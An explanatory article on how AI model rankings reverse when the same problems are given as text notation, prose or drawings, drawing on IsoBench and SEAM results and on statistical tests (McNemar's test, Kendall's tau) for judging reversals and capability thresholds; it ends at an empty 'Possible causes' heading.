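# AI Capability Rankings That Reverse With Task Format, and What Safety Thresholds Then Measure

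## What it means for a ranking to reverse with format

A capability ranking lists AI models in order of their scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. A tester can present the same problem as formal notation, prose or a picture, and the model that does best on one version sometimes loses to a rival on another. Developers publish these rankings when they release a model, customers use them to choose between models, and safety researchers use the underlying scores to judge how near a model is to a dangerous skill. All of them assume that the score depends on the skill and not on how the question is presented.

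The question matters in practice because some developers publish a scaling policy, a set of rules linking what their models can do to the safeguards they will apply. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which such a policy calls for stronger safeguards. To find out whether a model has reached one, evaluators try to draw out its best performance through prompts, tools or further training, a process called elicitation. If scores change with the format, a model can score above a threshold in one format and below it in another.

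### One problem in three formats

Take a network of five points and ask whether a path leads from point 1 to point 4. Mathematicians often write a network as an adjacency matrix, a square grid with one row and one column for each point, in which a 1 marks a direct link and a 0 marks its absence:

```
0 1 0 0 0
1 0 0 1 0
0 0 0 0 1
0 1 0 0 0
0 0 1 0 0
```

A reader finds a link to point 2 in row 1, then a link to point 4 in row 2, so point 1 connects to point 4. The same network can be a short story in which roads run from Ashby to Burton, from Burton to Denby and from Corby to Easton, and the question is whether a driver can get from Ashby to Denby. It can also be drawn as five dots and three lines, and most people would then see the answer at once.

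*IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested leading models of early 2024 on 128 problems of this kind, presenting each as a story, a matrix and a drawing. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo answered 95.1% of the stories correctly, 80.5% of the matrices and 75.8% of the drawings. A model that answered yes every time would have scored 50%.

A task's format is the modality, notation and wording a tester uses to present it to a model, along with the kind of answer requested. Modality is the channel through which the task reaches the model, which is text for the matrix and the story above and image for the drawing. Notation is the system of symbols used to write a problem, such as the adjacency matrix or the FEN code, which represents a chess position in one line of letters and digits.

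The three versions are matched, in that they carry the same information and have the same correct answer. Fu and colleagues call them isomorphic, meaning that a one-to-one rule converts each version into any other. In practice the match is never quite perfect. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) concede in *SEAM* that a drawing always adds small details that the symbols lack, such as line thickness and the placing of the dots. They also distinguish between matching text with a photograph of the words and matching it with a notation that is itself visual, such as a diagram. In their view, the photograph mainly tests whether a model can recognise characters, while the diagram tests whether it can reason from a spatial layout.

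### How text and pictures enter a model

A language model computes with numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens, which are short strings such as a word, a piece of a word or a digit. It then replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. The model processes the sequence of embeddings and produces its answer one token at a time.

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three parts. An image encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers, one for each small patch. A projector, a much smaller network, converts each list to the length and scale the language model requires. The language model then reads the results alongside the question "exactly as if they were token embeddings". In the paper's largest system, the encoder had about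 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the projector 50 million and the language model 743 billion.

Images lose detail on their way into the language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, and that the model then averages neighbouring patches to leave 256 visual tokens. Each token therefore represents a square 56 pixels wide, whatever that square contains. The matrix for the five points above is only 25 digits, and the model does not average them. Tang and colleagues also contrast text, which goes straight into the language model, with images, which first pass through an encoder and a projector in what they describe as a noisy process.

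Developers build this route in different ways. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's model compresses each two-by-two block of patch features into one visual token. To preserve detail, it also passes visual information from the middle of the encoder into the first layers of the language model. Its developers first trained the projector alone, then trained it together with the encoder and language model. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes the later Qwen3.5 as trained on mixed sequences of text, images and video, though it still has a separate image encoder. Two models that are equally good with text can thus differ considerably with images, and a ranking can reverse between the two formats only if models differ in this way.

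Ordinary picture benchmarks are a poor guide to the size of that difference because a model can often answer the questions without the images. Lee and colleagues fitted GLM-5.2, a text-only model, with an encoder and projector and tested it on the picture benchmark MMMU-Pro. It got 56.8% of the questions right with the images and 42.3% without them, compared with 12.2% for random guessing. Matched versions of a task avoid this problem if each contains everything needed to solve it and only one includes the picture.

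### Format gaps and rank reversals

A format gap is the difference between one model's scores on two matched versions of a task. On the connectivity problems, GPT-4 Turbo had a gap of 19.3 points between stories and drawings. One model's gap does not by itself determine whether the ranking of several models changes. If every model loses 20 points when the problems are presented as pictures, the ranking stays the same.

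A rank reversal concerns two models. Model A beats model B in one format and loses to it in another, by margins larger than chance explains. For that to happen the two models must have different format gaps, and the difference must be large enough. Subtracting the scores shows how large:

(A's lead in text) − (A's lead on images) = (A's format gap) − (B's format gap)

Suppose model A scores 80% in text and 50% on images, while model B scores 70% and 62%. A's gap between formats is 30 points and B's is 8. The 22-point difference exceeds A's 10-point lead in text, so B leads by 12 points on images. If A had lost only 15 points, it would still have led by 3. Unequal gaps can therefore reverse a ranking, but most leave it unchanged.

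With these invented numbers, both models would cross a 60% policy threshold in text, but only B would cross it on images. A model's best-format score is its highest score across the tested formats. That score is 80% for A and 70% for B, so an evaluator who tested only with images would underrate both models and rank them in the wrong order.

Scores close to the guessing rate need extra care. On yes-or-no questions, a weak model and a very weak one both score near 50%, so a format that is too hard hides any difference between models. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus got 94.5% of the connectivity stories right but only 53.1% of the drawings, barely above the guessing rate.

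### Testing whether a reversal is real

A score on 200 questions depends partly on which 200 questions the testers picked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from an endless pool of similar questions and works out how far the measured score is likely to fall from the score on the whole pool. The standard error expresses that distance. For questions marked right or wrong it is

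SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. A band of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score is its 95% interval, and a band calculated in this way contains the pool score about 95 times in 100. The lead of one model over another has a standard error too:

SE of (A − B) = √(SE of A² + SE of B²)

If the 95% interval around a lead excludes zero, chance is a poor explanation for the lead. In a reversal, the difference A − B must have opposite signs in the two formats, and both intervals must exclude zero. The results below are for the invented example, with 200 questions in each format.

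| Format | A | B | A − B | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 80% | 70% | +10 | 4.3 | +1.6 to +18.4 |
| Images | 50% | 62% | −12 | 4.9 | −21.7 to −2.3 |

The reversal barely passes. With 100 questions and the same percentages, both intervals would include zero, and the order would be unknown in either format. Miller calculates that, under assumptions he considers reasonable, a benchmark needs roughly 1,000 questions to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time, but many sets of matched problems are far smaller.

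The connectivity scores don't establish a reversal, although the order of the two models changes with format. GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus by 22.7 points on the drawings, with an interval from about 11 to 34. Claude 3 Opus led on the matrices, 82.0% to 80.5%, but that 1.5-point gap is two problems out of 128, and its interval runs from about 8 points in favour of GPT-4 Turbo to 11 in favour of Claude 3 Opus. The scores support a large difference with drawings and no measurable difference with matrices.

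Related questions and large numbers of comparisons can both make weak evidence look strong. Questions often come in families, such as several about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage tends to miss them all. Miller found that accounting for this made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Several wordings of one problem also form a family, and a tester who counts them as separate questions will get intervals that are too narrow. Comparing many pairs of models can also produce false reversals. If A truly leads in text and the two models are truly level on images, B will still show a convincing lead on images about one time in forty by chance. A study of 21 models contains 210 pairs, so searching them all for reversals could turn up several accidental ones.

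### Using the fact that models answer the same questions

The formula for A − B treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. Usually both models answer the same set, and they tend to find the same questions hard. Comparing them question by question removes that shared difficulty from the calculation and leaves a smaller standard error. For right-or-wrong answers the standard method is McNemar's test, which Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, set out in several versions. The test uses only the questions on which the models differ. If b is the number that A alone gets right and c the number that B alone gets right, the statistic is

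χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c)

If the models are equally good, b and c should differ only by chance, like the counts of heads and tails from a fair coin, and χ² will exceed 3.84 about one time in twenty. The counts below are one way the 200 invented questions could have produced the percentages above.

| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 130 | 84 |
| Only A right | 30 | 16 |
| Only B right | 10 | 40 |
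| Both models wrong | 30 | 60 |

In the paired test, χ² is 20²/40 = 10.0 for text and 24²/56 = 10.3 for images. Both are far above the threshold of 3.84, whereas the unpaired result barely passed its threshold. If every count were halved, leaving 100 questions in each format, the reversal would still pass the paired test but fail the unpaired one.

The same test works for a format gap. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare two models on the same items and to compare two ways of measuring one model's answers. In the second comparison, b and c count the items on which the two measurements disagree.

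*DRBENCHER* (2026) used McNemar's test to compare models on 268 shared questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%, a difference with a p-value of 0.243, meaning that equally good models would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2, which scored 10.6%, had a p-value below 0.001.

When b + c is small, the result can depend on which version of the test is used. Fagerland and colleagues reanalysed a medical study with 16 changes in one direction and 6 in the other. The plain formula gave a p-value of 0.033, below the usual 0.05 threshold, while the exact test gave 0.053, just above it. They found the exact test too cautious and recommend a variant, the mid-p test, which gave 0.035.

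McNemar's test needs the result on every question, but many papers publish only percentages, so readers have to use the unpaired formula instead. That formula is conservative when models partly agree about which questions are hard, as they usually do. A reversal that passes it would normally pass the paired test too, and one that fails narrowly might still pass the paired test. Claude 3 Opus's two-problem lead on matrices would fail both, because with b and c only 2 apart, χ² cannot exceed 2 whatever the individual answers were.

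### Comparing whole rankings

With more than two models, researchers often want one number for how far two rankings agree. Kendall's tau, written τ, takes every possible pair of models and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. For n models without ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Suppose the invented example also includes model C, which scores 66% in text and 49% on images, and model D, which scores 45% and 35%. The text order is then A, B, C, D and the image order is B, A, C, D. Five of the six pairs keep their order and only A and B switch, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

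If C gets four more of the 200 image questions right, its score rises to 51% and it moves past A. That makes two pairs that have changed places, and τ drops to 0.33. The change isn't substantive, because A and C are still within a point of each other. Kendall's tau counts a swap between nearly equal models the same as a swap between models 20 points apart.

Rewording a prompt can change how models rank. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ranked four models under five rewordings of a prompt, with the same model judging all the answers. On one reading-comprehension task, the average τ was 0.18, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 15 models under three prompts and found an average τ of 0.615, with some models moving by as many as ten places on one measure. Those models were in the middle of the ranking, where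 scores were so close that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move a model several places. The strong and weak groups stayed separate under all three prompts.

A low τ is therefore a reason to look for reversals, but pair-by-pair tests are needed to establish whether there are any. Where in the ranking the changes occur also matters. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) ranked seven vision-language models under 48 equivalent layouts of the same multiple-choice questions. On two of its five datasets, no model kept a stable rank. On two others, the leading model stayed first while the models below it changed places.

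## IsoBench: one problem as a picture, as mathematics and as prose

The connectivity problems in the previous section come from IsoBench, which Fu and colleagues published in 2024. It was one of the first benchmarks to give models the same problems as pictures and as text, and its two best models swapped ranks between the two formats. Developers have since replaced every model in the study. Later work found that most newer models still score lower with images than with text, and that some pairs still swap ranks when the format changes.

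### Ten tasks and their versions

IsoBench has 1,887 problems in four subjects. Each problem has one image version and one to three text versions. The sizes below come from the dataset description by Fu and colleagues.

| Subject | Tasks and number of problems | Text versions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Is a function even, odd or neither (384); is it convex or concave (256); how many breakpoints does it have (256) | Formula, program code |
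| Algorithms | Connectivity (128); maximum flow (128); are two networks the same apart from their labels (128) | Adjacency matrix, story |
| Science | Physics (75); chemistry (75) | Written description of a figure |
| Chess | Who won the game (257); what is the best move (200) | Three notations |

For mathematics and algorithms, software generated the problems at random and converted them between formats, so the versions match almost exactly. The formulas are in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the code uses SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The researchers also removed plots in which the relevant property was hard to see.

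The science questions are less well matched across formats. One of the researchers wrote the figure descriptions because those by GPT-4 tended to include some of the reasoning, but the researcher's descriptions sometimes do too. In one chemistry item from the dataset on Hugging Face, the question is which of two solutions has the higher concentration of green particles. The description says that the volumes are equal and that Solution B has more particles. A model given the picture has to count them, so part of the text advantage in science comes from work the writer had already done.

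### The reversal in the averages

The main results for the two leading models were as follows. The text columns are supposed to show each model's best text version.

| Subject | GPT-4 Turbo, image | Claude 3 Opus, image | GPT-4 Turbo, text | Claude 3 Opus, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 72.0 | 71.3 | 86.7 | 89.3 |
| Mathematics | 46.9 | 41.7 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Algorithms | 54.2 | 39.1 | 69.5 | 73.7 |
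| Chess | 27.6 | 21.0 | 42.8 | 33.4 |
| Published average | 50.2 | 43.3 | 68.9 | 72.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored highest on images and Claude 3 Opus scored highest on text. However, Claude's four text scores in the rows above average 70.6, not the published 72.0. The difference probably arises because the rows show physics alone and a chess notation that wasn't Claude's best. The published figure matches an average that uses the paper's detailed results for physics and chemistry together (90.0) and for Claude's best chess notation (38.2). GPT-4 Turbo's published average uses physics alone.

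When both models' text averages are calculated the same way, with both sciences and each model's best chess notation, Claude scores 71.9 and GPT-4 Turbo scores 69.9. Claude still leads, but by 2.0 points instead of 3.1. Applying the unpaired formula to each task and combining the results gives the 2.0-point lead a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 4.6 points. GPT-4 Turbo's 6.9-point lead on images has an interval from about 3.5 to 10.3. The averages therefore show that GPT-4 Turbo was better with images but leave some doubt about which model was better with text. The individual tasks provide stronger evidence of a reversal.

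Fu and colleagues list two OpenAI models under the name "GPT-4 Turbo", one for text and one that accepts images, but only one version of Claude 3 Opus. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's format gap could therefore come from differences between those two models.

### Maximum flow in three formats

Solving a maximum-flow problem means finding the most that can pass through a network from a source to a sink, like water through pipes, when each link has a limited capacity. In one IsoBench problem, the source is point 0 and the sink is point 4. The table below shows its matrix with labels added and a dash in place of each zero.

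| | To 0 | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 | – | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| From 1 | – | – | – | – | 7 |
| From 2 | – | 6 | – | – | 4 |
| From 3 | – | 5 | 6 | – | 6 |
| From 4 | – | – | – | – | – |

The 7 in the first row means that up to 7 units can flow from point 0 to point 1. Those 7 units can continue to point 4. Another 4 units can go through point 2, another 3 units through point 3, and 2 more units directly from point 0 to point 4, for a total of 16. The links out of point 0 can't carry more than that, so the answer is 16. Claude 3 Opus solved this problem from the matrix, using the same four routes.

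In the drawing, the links are arrows and the capacities are green numbers beside them. A model has to match each number to its arrow and see which way the arrow points before it can calculate anything. Guessing would get about 4% of these problems right.

| Format | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 Turbo's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | 36.7% | 12.5% | +24.2 | +14 to +34 |
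| Matrix | 32.8% | 56.3% | −23.5 | −35 to −12 |
| Prose | 56.3% | 73.4% | −17.1 | −29 to −6 |

The ranking clearly reversed: GPT-4 Turbo led with the drawings and Claude led with both kinds of text, and none of the intervals includes zero. Claude scored 60.9 points lower with drawings than with prose, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 19.6 points lower. The 41.3-point difference between those drops exceeded Claude's 17.1-point lead with prose.

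GPT-4 Turbo did slightly better with the drawings than with the matrices, although the difference is only five problems. Its accuracy fell about as much when a matrix replaced the prose as when a picture did. Models generally do better with text, but GPT-4 Turbo departs further from that pattern on convexity, which is whether a curve bends upwards like a bowl or downwards like a dome. It got 74.8% right from plots and 65.6% from formulas, while Claude got 49.6% and 91.4%. GPT-4 Turbo therefore led Claude by 25 points with plots and trailed it by 26 with formulas.

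### Chess and the choice of notation

IsoBench writes chess in three text notations. Portable Game Notation (PGN) lists every move of the game. FEN gives only the position at the end. The third, which the paper calls algebraic notation layout, lists the pieces and their squares. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of chess evaluation, explains that a reader of PGN has to replay the moves to find out where the pieces are.

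In the winner-identification task, a model has to say whether White won, Black won or neither did. In the puzzles, it has to find the best move. The published chess score is the unweighted average of the scores on the two tasks.

| Format | GPT-4 Turbo: winner | Puzzles | Average | Claude 3 Opus: winner | Puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the board | 54.3 | 1.0 | 27.65 | 41.5 | 0.5 | 21.0 |
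| List of pieces | 50.4 | 1.0 | 25.7 | 60.1 | 1.0 | 30.55 |
| FEN | 50.4 | 4.5 | 27.45 | 74.4 | 2.0 | 38.2 |
| PGN | 85.7 | 0.0 | 42.85 | 66.3 | 0.5 | 33.4 |

GPT-4 Turbo identified the winner more often from PGN, by 19.4 points, and Claude did so more often from FEN, by 24.0 points. With 257 games, both leads are much larger than chance would likely produce. The puzzles were so hard that they add almost nothing to the comparison, and including them in the average roughly halves the difference between the models.

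The published text scores for chess are 42.8 for GPT-4 Turbo and 33.4 for Claude, which match the PGN row. If the researchers had used FEN, the scores would have been about 27.5 and 38.2, and Claude would have led by almost 11 points instead of trailing by 9. GPT-4 Turbo also led with pictures of the board, so with FEN the ranking would have reversed between images and text instead of staying the same.

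FEN is the better match for the picture, since both show only the final position. PGN contains more information, and many different games can end in the same position, so no rule can recover the PGN from the FEN. The two formats are therefore not isomorphic by the paper's definition. PGN records can also include the result, but the seven models that took the text version scored between 52% and 86%, which suggests that they weren't simply copying it.

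Across those seven models, Kendall's tau between the PGN and FEN rankings for winner identification is −0.24, so more pairs change order than keep it. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro fell from 69.8% with PGN to 8.1% with FEN. Guessing would be expected to score 33.3%, and five of the seven models scored below that with FEN. Fu and colleagues noticed that weaker models often gave one default answer regardless of the problem, which could explain such low scores. The negative tau therefore reflects some models failing to use FEN at all, as well as differences in how well they read it.

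Mathematics has a cleaner example, because a formula and its program code carry the same information. In the breakpoint task, the model counts the places where a line made of straight segments changes slope. Claude scored 98.4% with formulas, against 86.7% for GPT-4 Turbo, but GPT-4 Turbo led with code, 96.1% to 90.2%. The intervals for both differences exclude zero, though the lead with code is small enough that it could be a chance result of comparing so many tasks. "Text" covers several formats, so a tester who reports a single text score has to choose one, and that choice sometimes determines which model leads.

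### Why the scores differ

Fu and colleagues suggest that the image features reaching the language model are too coarse for counting objects or reading a plot. They did not test this directly, but they reviewed wrong answers by hand and found many recognition errors, such as GPT-4 describing a plot as symmetrical when its two top corners differed. The closest they came to a test was IsoScratchPad, in which each model described the drawing in words and then solved the problem from its own description. Claude got 22.7% of the maximum-flow problems right with this method, against 73.4% from the correct prose. GPT-4 Turbo got 52.3%, close to its 56.3% from the correct prose. Poor reading of the drawings therefore explains most of Claude's loss, but much less of GPT-4 Turbo's.

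Newer models seem to have less trouble reading a problem from a picture, at least when the picture contains words. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) presented mathematics problems as text and as images of the same text. In 92.36% of the wrong answers on images, the model had extracted the problem correctly. That result doesn't directly apply to a network diagram, where the model must work out which number belongs to which arrow.

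Another explanation is that models do better with notations that were common in their training data. Fu and colleagues took this from earlier research and did not test it. Some evidence from chess supports it. Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI paper disclosing that GPT-4's training data included games in PGN, the notation in which GPT-4 Turbo did best. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) trained language models to play chess and found that they learned with the standard notation for moves but did much worse with a rarer one. The paper suggests that familiarity may explain the difference, but it did not measure how often either notation appeared in the original training data. None of this explains why Claude did better with FEN.

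The researchers also noticed that models gave shorter answers to image questions and sometimes skipped the reasoning even when the prompt asked for it, but they did not test whether this caused the errors. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) later tested this in *Reading, Not Thinking*, using seven models and questions rendered as images of text. Most of the models wrote answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter when they received an image. The team then trained two open models, each on the reasoning it had produced from text, paired with the image version of the question. Accuracy on images rose to the text level or above it. This is good evidence that short reasoning causes much of the gap for images of text, but the study did not include IsoBench's drawings and plots.

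### Newer models on the same problems

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compose and Fuse*, ran IsoBench on four small open models, which averaged 58.7% on images and 66.2% on text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni came last on images and first on text, but the gaps are too small to establish a reversal. It trailed the best image score by 2.7 points and led the second-best text score by 1.0.

More recently, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested ten models on two of the ten tasks, maximum flow and even and odd functions, with extended reasoning switched off. Text scores were higher than image scores in 19 of 20 comparisons. The median gap was 13.7 points for functions and 31.6 for maximum flow. Extended reasoning might have narrowed these gaps. *TokenSwap* (2026), which replaced words in questions with matching pictures, found smaller losses among reasoning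 models, although every model it tested lost some accuracy.

The results for three of the ten models on maximum flow show what has changed since 2024.

| Model | Matrix | Drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.3% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 26.6% | 55.5% |

Anthropic's model now beats OpenAI's in both formats, so the ranking of those two companies' models no longer reverses on this task. There is a new reversal between GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model from Alibaba. GPT-5.6 Terra led by 54.7 points with matrices but trailed by 16.4 with drawings, with an interval of about 4 to 28 points in Qwen's favour.

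That reversal depended on the prompt. Javadov and colleagues also used a prompt that asked each model to explain how its answer depended on the input, and with it GPT-5.6 Terra led in both formats. Its score on the drawings rose to 62.5% and Qwen's fell to 33.6%, partly because some answers under this prompt were cut off or unreadable. GPT-5.6 Terra still led with matrices, 69.5% to 18.0%.

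## SEAM: chess, chemistry, music and graphs in two notations

In early 2024, the leading models on IsoBench swapped ranks when problems were presented as pictures instead of text. SEAM, which Tang and colleagues published in 2025, tested 21 newer models on 3,200 questions, each presented once in a standard text notation and once as a standard drawing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first with text and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini ranked first with drawings, and each ranked fourth in the other format.

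### Sixteen tasks in four subjects

Each subject has four tasks, and each task has 200 questions with four answer options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | Text notation | Drawing | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | FEN | Board | Find a piece that attacks two others at once; pick the legal move; find the best move; judge who is ahead |
| Chemistry | SMILES | Structural diagram | Count carbon atoms; count hydrogen atoms; estimate molecular weight; match a description |
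| Music | ABC | Sheet music | Count a given note; count the measures; name the musical form; find a rhythm |
| Graphs | Adjacency matrix | Dots and lines | Find a cycle; count paths; find a valid path; list points in order of distance |

SMILES represents a molecule as a string of characters, such as CCO for ethanol, and ABC represents a tune as letters. In mathematics, a graph is a network of points and links. Standard software turned each text version into a drawing.

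The researchers designed the wrong options to keep scores away from both 100% and the guessing rate. In the carbon-counting task, for example, the wrong answers are off by multiples of three. In two of the graph tasks, the links have arrows, and one wrong option is a route that exists only if the reader ignores the arrows' direction.

SEAM uses drawings rather than images of text, because a model could transcribe an image of a FEN string and then solve the text version. The kind of image can affect scores. *TokenSwap* mainly used pictures of the things that words named, but also tested images of the words themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.4% with ordinary text, 97.6% with images of the words and 92.6% with pictures of the things.

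The size of a model's format gap also varies from one benchmark to another. Eight models were tested on both SEAM and *TokenSwap*. Their accuracies on the two were strongly correlated (0.81 for text and 0.91 for images), but their format gaps were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Several of the eight scored not far above the guessing rate on SEAM, which may have hidden some of the relationship between the gaps.

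### The graph tasks

SEAM's largest reversal between two leading models occurs on its 800 graph questions. Tang and colleagues also gave models each graph's matrix and drawing together.

| Format | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Claude's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | 97.4% | 79.1% | +18.3 | +15 to +21 |
| Drawing | 39.4% | 68.4% | −29.0 | −34 to −24 |
| Both together | 93.6% | 99.9% | −6.3 | −8 to −5 |

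The standard error of Claude's lead with matrices is

√(0.974 × 0.026/800 + 0.791 × 0.209/800) ≈ 0.015

or 1.5 points, so the lead is about 12 standard errors. GPT-5's lead with drawings has a standard error of 2.4 points and is also about 12 standard errors. Even if related questions made both errors three times as large, as Miller found on a reading benchmark, each lead would still be about four standard errors. Chance is not a plausible explanation for this reversal.

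Claude's format gap is 58.0 points, wide enough for a capability threshold to fall inside it, and GPT-5's is 10.7.

The combined scores, however, cast doubt on GPT-5's result in text. The drawing contains nothing that the matrix lacks, yet adding it raised GPT-5's score from 79.1% to 99.9%. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano also rose, from 78.8% and 76.8% to at least 99%. Perhaps these models misread some convention in the text version, such as which way a link in the matrix points, and the arrows in the drawing corrected the mistake. An average of 79% would fit a model that solved three of the tasks perfectly and missed most of the fourth. This is a guess from the averages, but if it is correct, a sentence in the prompt explaining the convention might have removed Claude's lead in text, while GPT-5 would still have led by 29 points with drawings.

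Other models did worse with both formats than with the matrix alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 73.9% to 47.3% when it received the drawing as well.

### The other three subjects

Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 compare quite differently outside the graph tasks.

| Subject | Claude, text | GPT-5, text | Claude, drawing | GPT-5, drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 80.6 | 71.0 | 71.8 | 74.6 |
| Chemistry | 94.5 | 91.0 | 85.1 | 75.8 |
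| Music | 58.1 | 80.6 | 34.8 | 34.3 |
| Graphs | 97.4 | 79.1 | 39.4 | 68.4 |
| All four | 82.7 | 80.4 | 57.8 | 63.2 |

In chess, the models' ranking changes with the format, but GPT-5's 2.8-point lead with drawings could be due to chance. In chemistry, Claude leads in both formats. In music, GPT-5 leads by 22.5 points in text, but that lead disappears with sheet music, where no model scored above 41%.

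Averaged over all four subjects, Claude leads in text by 2.3 points and GPT-5 leads with drawings by 5.4, and both leads are larger than chance would explain. Without the graph tasks, both leads would switch. GPT-5 would lead in text, 80.9% to 77.7%, and Claude would lead with drawings, 63.9% to 61.6%, although the lead with drawings is just within what chance could explain. The averages therefore depend partly on the choice of subjects.

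### How far the two rankings agree

The ten proprietary models in SEAM are all from OpenAI and Anthropic. They appear below in order of their text scores.

| Model | Text | Drawing | Format gap | Rank with drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 82.7 | 57.8 | 24.9 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.8 | 54.5 | 26.3 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 80.4 | 63.2 | 17.2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.7 | 65.3 | 13.4 | 1 |
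| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.3 | 59.1 | 15.2 | 3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.9 | 51.0 | 18.9 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.5 | 56.0 | 10.5 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 63.5 | 48.2 | 15.3 | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.5 | 41.1 | 14.4 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.0 | 43.3 | 9.7 | 9 |

Ten models form 45 pairs. Ten pairs change order between the formats and 35 keep it, so Kendall's τ is (35 − 10)/45, or about 0.56. Adding the 11 open models, most of which score much lower in both formats, raises τ to 0.84.

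Seven of the ten swaps are among the five models that are best at text. Those five form ten pairs, so their τ is (3 − 7)/10, or −0.4. The five weaker models have two swaps among themselves and a τ of 0.6.

The ranking is least stable at the top because the strongest models have similar text scores but lose very different amounts with drawings. The top five span 8.4 points in text, while their format gaps differ by up to 12.9 points, which is enough to reorder them. Among the bottom five, text scores span 16.9 points and format gaps differ by up to 9.2.

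The τ of −0.4 needs some caution because it comes from selecting the top five models by text score after seeing the scores. That selection keeps models with similar text scores and discards the easy comparisons between strong and weak ones, which lowers τ. Selecting the five best models with drawings instead gives a τ of 0.2. With only five models, two unrelated rankings would produce a τ of −0.4 or lower about a quarter of the time. The scores are good evidence that text rank is a poor guide to drawing rank among these top models, but they don't establish that the two rankings are opposed. Without the graph tasks, τ rises to 0 for the same five models and to 0.64 for all ten.

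Some of the ten swaps are also too small to count as reversals. By the unpaired formula, five have a large enough gap in both formats: Claude Opus 4.1 with GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-5 nano with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4's lead over GPT-5 mini in text is barely large enough. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also swap places, but their scores are too close to separate them in either format.

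### Whether a model gives the same answer twice

A model could score 60% in both formats but get different questions right in each. Tang and colleagues therefore report an agreement rate, the share of questions on which a model picks the same option from the text as from the drawing.

Some agreement is bound to happen by chance. Suppose a model has accuracy p in both formats and its two answers are otherwise unrelated. Both answers are right on p² of the questions and both are wrong on (1 − p)². When both are wrong, they land on the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time. The expected agreement is therefore

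p² + (1 − p)²/3

This baseline is 0.25 for a model that guesses and 1 for a model that is always right, so agreement between the two formats rises with accuracy even if a model's answers in them are otherwise unrelated.

GPT-5's accuracies are unequal, 0.804 in text and 0.632 with drawings, so the calculation has to use both:

0.804 × 0.632 + (0.196 × 0.368)/3 ≈ 0.53

GPT-5's measured agreement was 0.627, about 9.5 points above the baseline. The highest possible agreement was 0.828, because a 17.2-point difference in accuracy means at least 17.2% of the answers must differ. GPT-5's score was roughly a third of the way from the baseline to that maximum.

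Tang and colleagues conclude that most models are much closer to the baseline than to perfect agreement. GPT-5's distance from the baseline depends on which accuracy is used to calculate it. The average on their leaderboard, 0.765, includes questions given in both formats at once. Using it would produce a baseline of 0.604, and GPT-5 would appear to be only 2 points above chance. The separate text-only and drawing-only accuracies are the better choice because the agreement rate compares text alone with drawings alone.

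Agreement above the baseline can arise without shared reasoning, because some questions are easier than others in any format and a model will tend to get those right in both notations. Calculating GPT-5's baseline separately for each subject and averaging the results still gives 0.53, so differences between subjects do not explain the excess, though differences between questions within a subject might.

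GPT-5 still changed its answer on 37% of the questions when the format switched between text and a drawing. Leading OpenAI and Anthropic models agreed with each other on 64% to 75% of questions in text, so GPT-5's text answers matched a competitor's at least as often as they matched its own answers to the drawings. Much of this is because models are more accurate with text.

### Possible causes

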